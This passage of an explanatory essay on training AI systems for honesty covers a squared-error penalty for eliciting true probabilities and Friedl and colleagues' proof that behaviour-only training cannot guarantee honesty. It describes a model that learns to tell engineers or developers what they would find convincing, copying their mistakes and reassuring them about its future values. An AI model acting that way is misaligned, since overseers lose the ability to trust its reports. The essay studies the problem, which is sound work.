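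Developers can give a model an incentive to state its real probability by penalizing it by the squared difference between the number it states and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A model that believes the chance of yes is 55% expects a penalty of about 0.25 if it says 55%, and about 0.44 if it says 99%. To apply the penalty, developers would have to learn the outcome by testing the model or its successors after the capability gain.

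Training an AI to be honest about things that nobody can check is harder. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with an engineer marking its answers. Even if every mark is right, the AI might learn either to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would think. Both habits earn full marks until the AI meets code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that training can't guarantee honesty if it judges only behaviour and doesn't favour any AI over others that perform equally well. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the AI that scores best will be one that copies them.

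Questions about a model's future values are an extreme case of this, because nobody can check the answers when the model gives them. A model that has always been honest about checkable facts might still answer these questions by saying what its developers would find convincing. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Training might still favour honesty in practice, and developers who can read a model's internal activity have evidence that the proof leaves out.

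Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the people questioning it think about the world in terms of the same variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption it is unclear what an honest answer would be, since a question may refer to something the AI has no concept of. The forager was in that position when the questioner asked about her genes, and a model may be in it when developers ask how it would use an ability that nobody has yet imagined. The best answer then is "I don't know", but developers won't hear it if they have trained the model to reassure them.
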